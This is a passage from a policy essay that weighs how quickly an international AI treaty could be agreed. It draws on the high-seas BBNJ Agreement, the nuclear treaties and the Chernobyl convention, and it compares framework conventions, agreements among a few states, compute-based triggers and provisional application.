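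National action is therefore easier to defend as a first step than as a full substitute for a treaty. Governments can require incident reports or safety tests now and lose nothing if a treaty later requires the same. But the quicker agreements on the high seas took three to six years and did not address most of the growing pressures on marine life.

### Speed after a shock

Supporters of an AI treaty can answer that the BBNJ talks were slow because few leaders thought them urgent. No disaster forced a decision on the high seas, and governments lost little by waiting another year. By contrast, states wrote a convention within months of the Chernobyl accident.

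*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a similar opening after the invention of the atomic bomb. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered plans that would normally have seemed naive. The best known is the American Baruch Plan, under which states would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats the warnings of AI company leaders as reason enough for urgent legal work, which suggests that governments need not wait for a disaster.

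The nuclear record is less encouraging after those first years. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* dates the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency to 1956 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore came almost 25 years after Hiroshima, which is longer than the BBNJ process took. The 1991 START treaty took nine years of intermittent talks, even though it involved only two governments.

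A shock therefore seems to speed up some agreements more than others. The Chernobyl convention mainly required states to report accidents, which was a small burden. Limits on a technology that governments consider vital to their security took decades, even though everyone had seen what it could do. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts similar trouble for AI, where even talks that began in good faith after a crisis would run into disputes over intrusive monitoring.

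Anyone who waits for a shock also assumes that people can recover from it. NUS's *We Can't Wait for an AI Crisis Before Taking Action* argues against waiting and calls for a blueprint for an international AI agency. A finished draft could help even if no government wants it yet, as the guidelines behind the Chernobyl convention did.

### A late treaty that leaves the gap open

A treaty can take two decades and still lack power over the main problem. Parties to the BBNJ Agreement can create a protected area, but they can only recommend that other bodies restrict fishing or mining there. For *Battering of global cooperation clouds future of high seas treaty*, Dialogue Earth asked what would happen if a protected area clashed with mining rules and was told it was premature to comment. Lynda Goldsworthy of the University of Tasmania said in the same article that the treaty underestimates how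 hard it will be to get proposals for particular areas through.

AI governance could follow the same course. In ten years, safety institutes, standards bodies and national regulators might each claim a mandate over part of AI, and their governments might insist that a new treaty leave those mandates unchanged. The treaty would then add meetings and reports without changing what those bodies do.

But the BBNJ Agreement did close the gap where no body had a mandate, for example by requiring notice of bioprospecting. The clearest gap in AI governance is of this kind, since no global body exists to receive incident reports. Few international AI bodies have binding powers yet, so a treaty written soon would have little to defer to. A later treaty will have to work around each body that governments create in the meantime, which is a reason to start early even if AI progress slows.

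### The risk of fixing a bad design

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues gave the best-known warning against haste. They asked whether one central institution or many separate ones should govern AI, and found good arguments on both sides. A central body can prevent contradictory rules. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged the use of chemicals called HFCs to protect the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict. A single body also saves poorer countries and campaign groups the cost of attending many meetings.

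A central body may be hard to repair. Companies seeking influence have only one institution to lobby. Its procedures can outlast the conditions that produced them, as at the International Labour Organization, which struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. If a prominent AI institution failed in public, governments might lose faith in better proposals too. Cihon and colleagues write that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because a weak body that survived could block stronger ones.

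Negotiators wrote detailed UNCLOS rules for deep-sea mining when the industry barely existed, and governments had to change them in 1994.

Later papers give more weight to the drawbacks of waiting. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, worry that a series of separate AI treaties would fragment the law. They prefer a broad framework, although Maas also co-wrote the 2020 warning. Scher and colleagues argue that delay makes any agreement harder to verify, because AI chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities.

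The 2020 paper partly supports them. It recommended watching for now to see whether existing bodies conflict, or coordinate and fill the gaps themselves, and it warned that slow rule-making lets powerful actors set the terms in practice. Six years later, existing bodies have not filled the gap on incident reports. The warning therefore supports cautious design more than it supports postponing talks. Cihon and colleagues suggest renegotiating at fixed intervals, adding parts separately, and using sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless states renew it.

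### How far the ocean case carries over

Hatz argues that a historical comparison can be useful even when the two subjects differ, because the differences may show what will not work. Five differences between the high seas and AI affect how reliable the dates above are.

Far fewer organisations develop advanced AI than use the ocean, which should make an AI agreement easier to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. But the difference from the high seas is smaller than it looks, because a few countries do most of the high-seas fishing and a handful of governments held up the BBNJ talks. Having few key states speeds up negotiations only if those states want an agreement.

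AI's military value is a greater obstacle. The BBNJ Agreement exempts warships, but its supporters gave up little by accepting this because navies were not the main threat to corals. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would leave out many of the systems that governments most fear their rivals having. Without the exemption, defence ministries would have to accept limits on their own systems, so agreement would probably take longer than it did for the high seas treaty.

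Compliance would also be harder to check, because satellites can follow many fishing vessels but anyone with the files can copy a trained model. Training a leading model is easier to detect because it takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues want to monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Their draft treaty gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but its executive council must approve each such inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, although each would also run its own verification effort. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection.

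The BBNJ delegates needed more than five years to write the text, even though they could borrow courts, definitions and a division of duties between states from UNCLOS. AI has no comparable general treaty, so negotiators would have to agree on much of this from scratch. But they would not inherit old disputes such as the one over common heritage.

The effect of delay may also differ for AI. Oceanic sharks declined over decades, and strict catch limits can still help the survivors recover. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when training will give a model dangerous abilities. Once such a model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as how models are trained. If AI causes harm gradually, a treaty in 2035 could still prevent much of it, but a treaty could be useless after a sudden catastrophe. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the ocean's history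 provides no evidence either way.

Of these differences, only the small number of developers clearly favours speed. The dates in the table are therefore not a worst case.

### Faster designs

Half of the BBNJ process passed before states decided to negotiate a treaty, and only an eighth came after they adopted one. Starting negotiations earlier could therefore save far more time than speeding up ratification.

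Under a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and institutions, then add detailed rules in separate protocols. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* takes this approach, and Scholefield and colleagues count nine possible protocols in it, on subjects from sharing AI's benefits to managing its risks. This design would mainly shorten the negotiating conference, which took 2,003 days for the high seas treaty, because delegates could adopt a text before settling the hardest questions. It might also shorten the years before the conference. A comment in the online discussion *What exactly would an international AI treaty say?* argues that states usually agree on a common goal first and work out the details in the talks.

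If a framework treaty leaves the important rules to later protocols, those rules may come late or turn out weak. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* describes how decades of conferences led to the climate framework of 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which failed to stem global emissions. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* favors the 2015 agreement as a model because it is more flexible than a classic treaty, though flexibility makes it easier for a government to promise little. To keep the process moving, Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols in the framework itself, with a timetable for each.

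Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, reverse this order. Their draft sets a limit on computing immediately and leaves the enforcement agency to later talks. That would protect the strictest rule from delay, but for some time no international body would be responsible for enforcing it.

**Agreement among a few leading states.** Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China and bring in others later. This could remove much of the 3,866 days the UN took to decide on a treaty, since no other state would have to consent. It could also shorten the conference, although START took two governments nine years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to halt AI development, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. The US–China dialogue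 announced in September 2026 resembles such a first step.

Other countries would bear much of the burden. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear order say it divides the world into privileged states and the rest, and a club of AI powers could do the same. A country like Australia might have to follow rules it did not help write. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, with sanctions as a possible way to persuade them, but using sanctions would make the agreement look less like a common effort.

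**A low threshold for entry into force** would shorten the wait for ratifications, but probably not by much. The BBNJ Agreement took 823 days to collect the 60 it needed, and a threshold of 30 would have brought it into force only fifteen weeks earlier. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications and had one after two years. A low threshold helps states that are ready to join but doesn't persuade the others, and it can produce a treaty that binds none of the leading developers.

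An AI treaty could instead take effect once the countries that have joined hold a set share of the world's AI chips, much as the Kyoto Protocol used a share of emissions. The treaty would then cover most of the industry from its first day, but the United States could probably block it by not joining.

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Many states applied the 1994 agreement on seabed mining from November 1994, although it did not enter into force until July 1996. Provisional application could have covered most of the 943 days between the BBNJ Agreement's adoption and its entry into force.

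Only willing governments would take part, and a state can normally stop by announcing that it does not intend to join. Some constitutions also prevent a government from taking on such duties before parliament approves them. The method would suit a duty to report AI incidents better than inspections of private data centres, because a ministry could begin reporting quickly, while inspections would usually need a new law.

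States could agree now on restrictions that apply only once AI reaches a certain level of capability. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty roughly like this, which uses the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in for capability. Developers who exceed a set amount would need audits of their models, security and management. A network of safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

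This design could save the most time before negotiations begin. In the BBNJ talks, opponents wanted proof of a legal gap before they would discuss a treaty. A government that doubts that AI is dangerous could more easily accept a rule it expects never to apply, while a worried government would get the protection it wants if the doubters are wrong.

However, someone would have to decide when AI has reached the agreed level. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first computing limits anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Testing what a model can do would be a more direct measure, but the UK's safety institute says such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues also object that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a treaty triggered by them may take effect only after the model it was meant to prevent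 exists.

Any fixed number would also need frequent revision. *If Anyone Builds It* would let the head of the treaty's agency change the limits immediately where waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, by majority vote if its members could not agree within 24 hours. Under the BBNJ Agreement, an ordinary decision becomes binding 120 days after the parties adopt it. The faster procedure could keep up with AI much better, but governments would have to let one official change the rules for their most valuable companies immediately.
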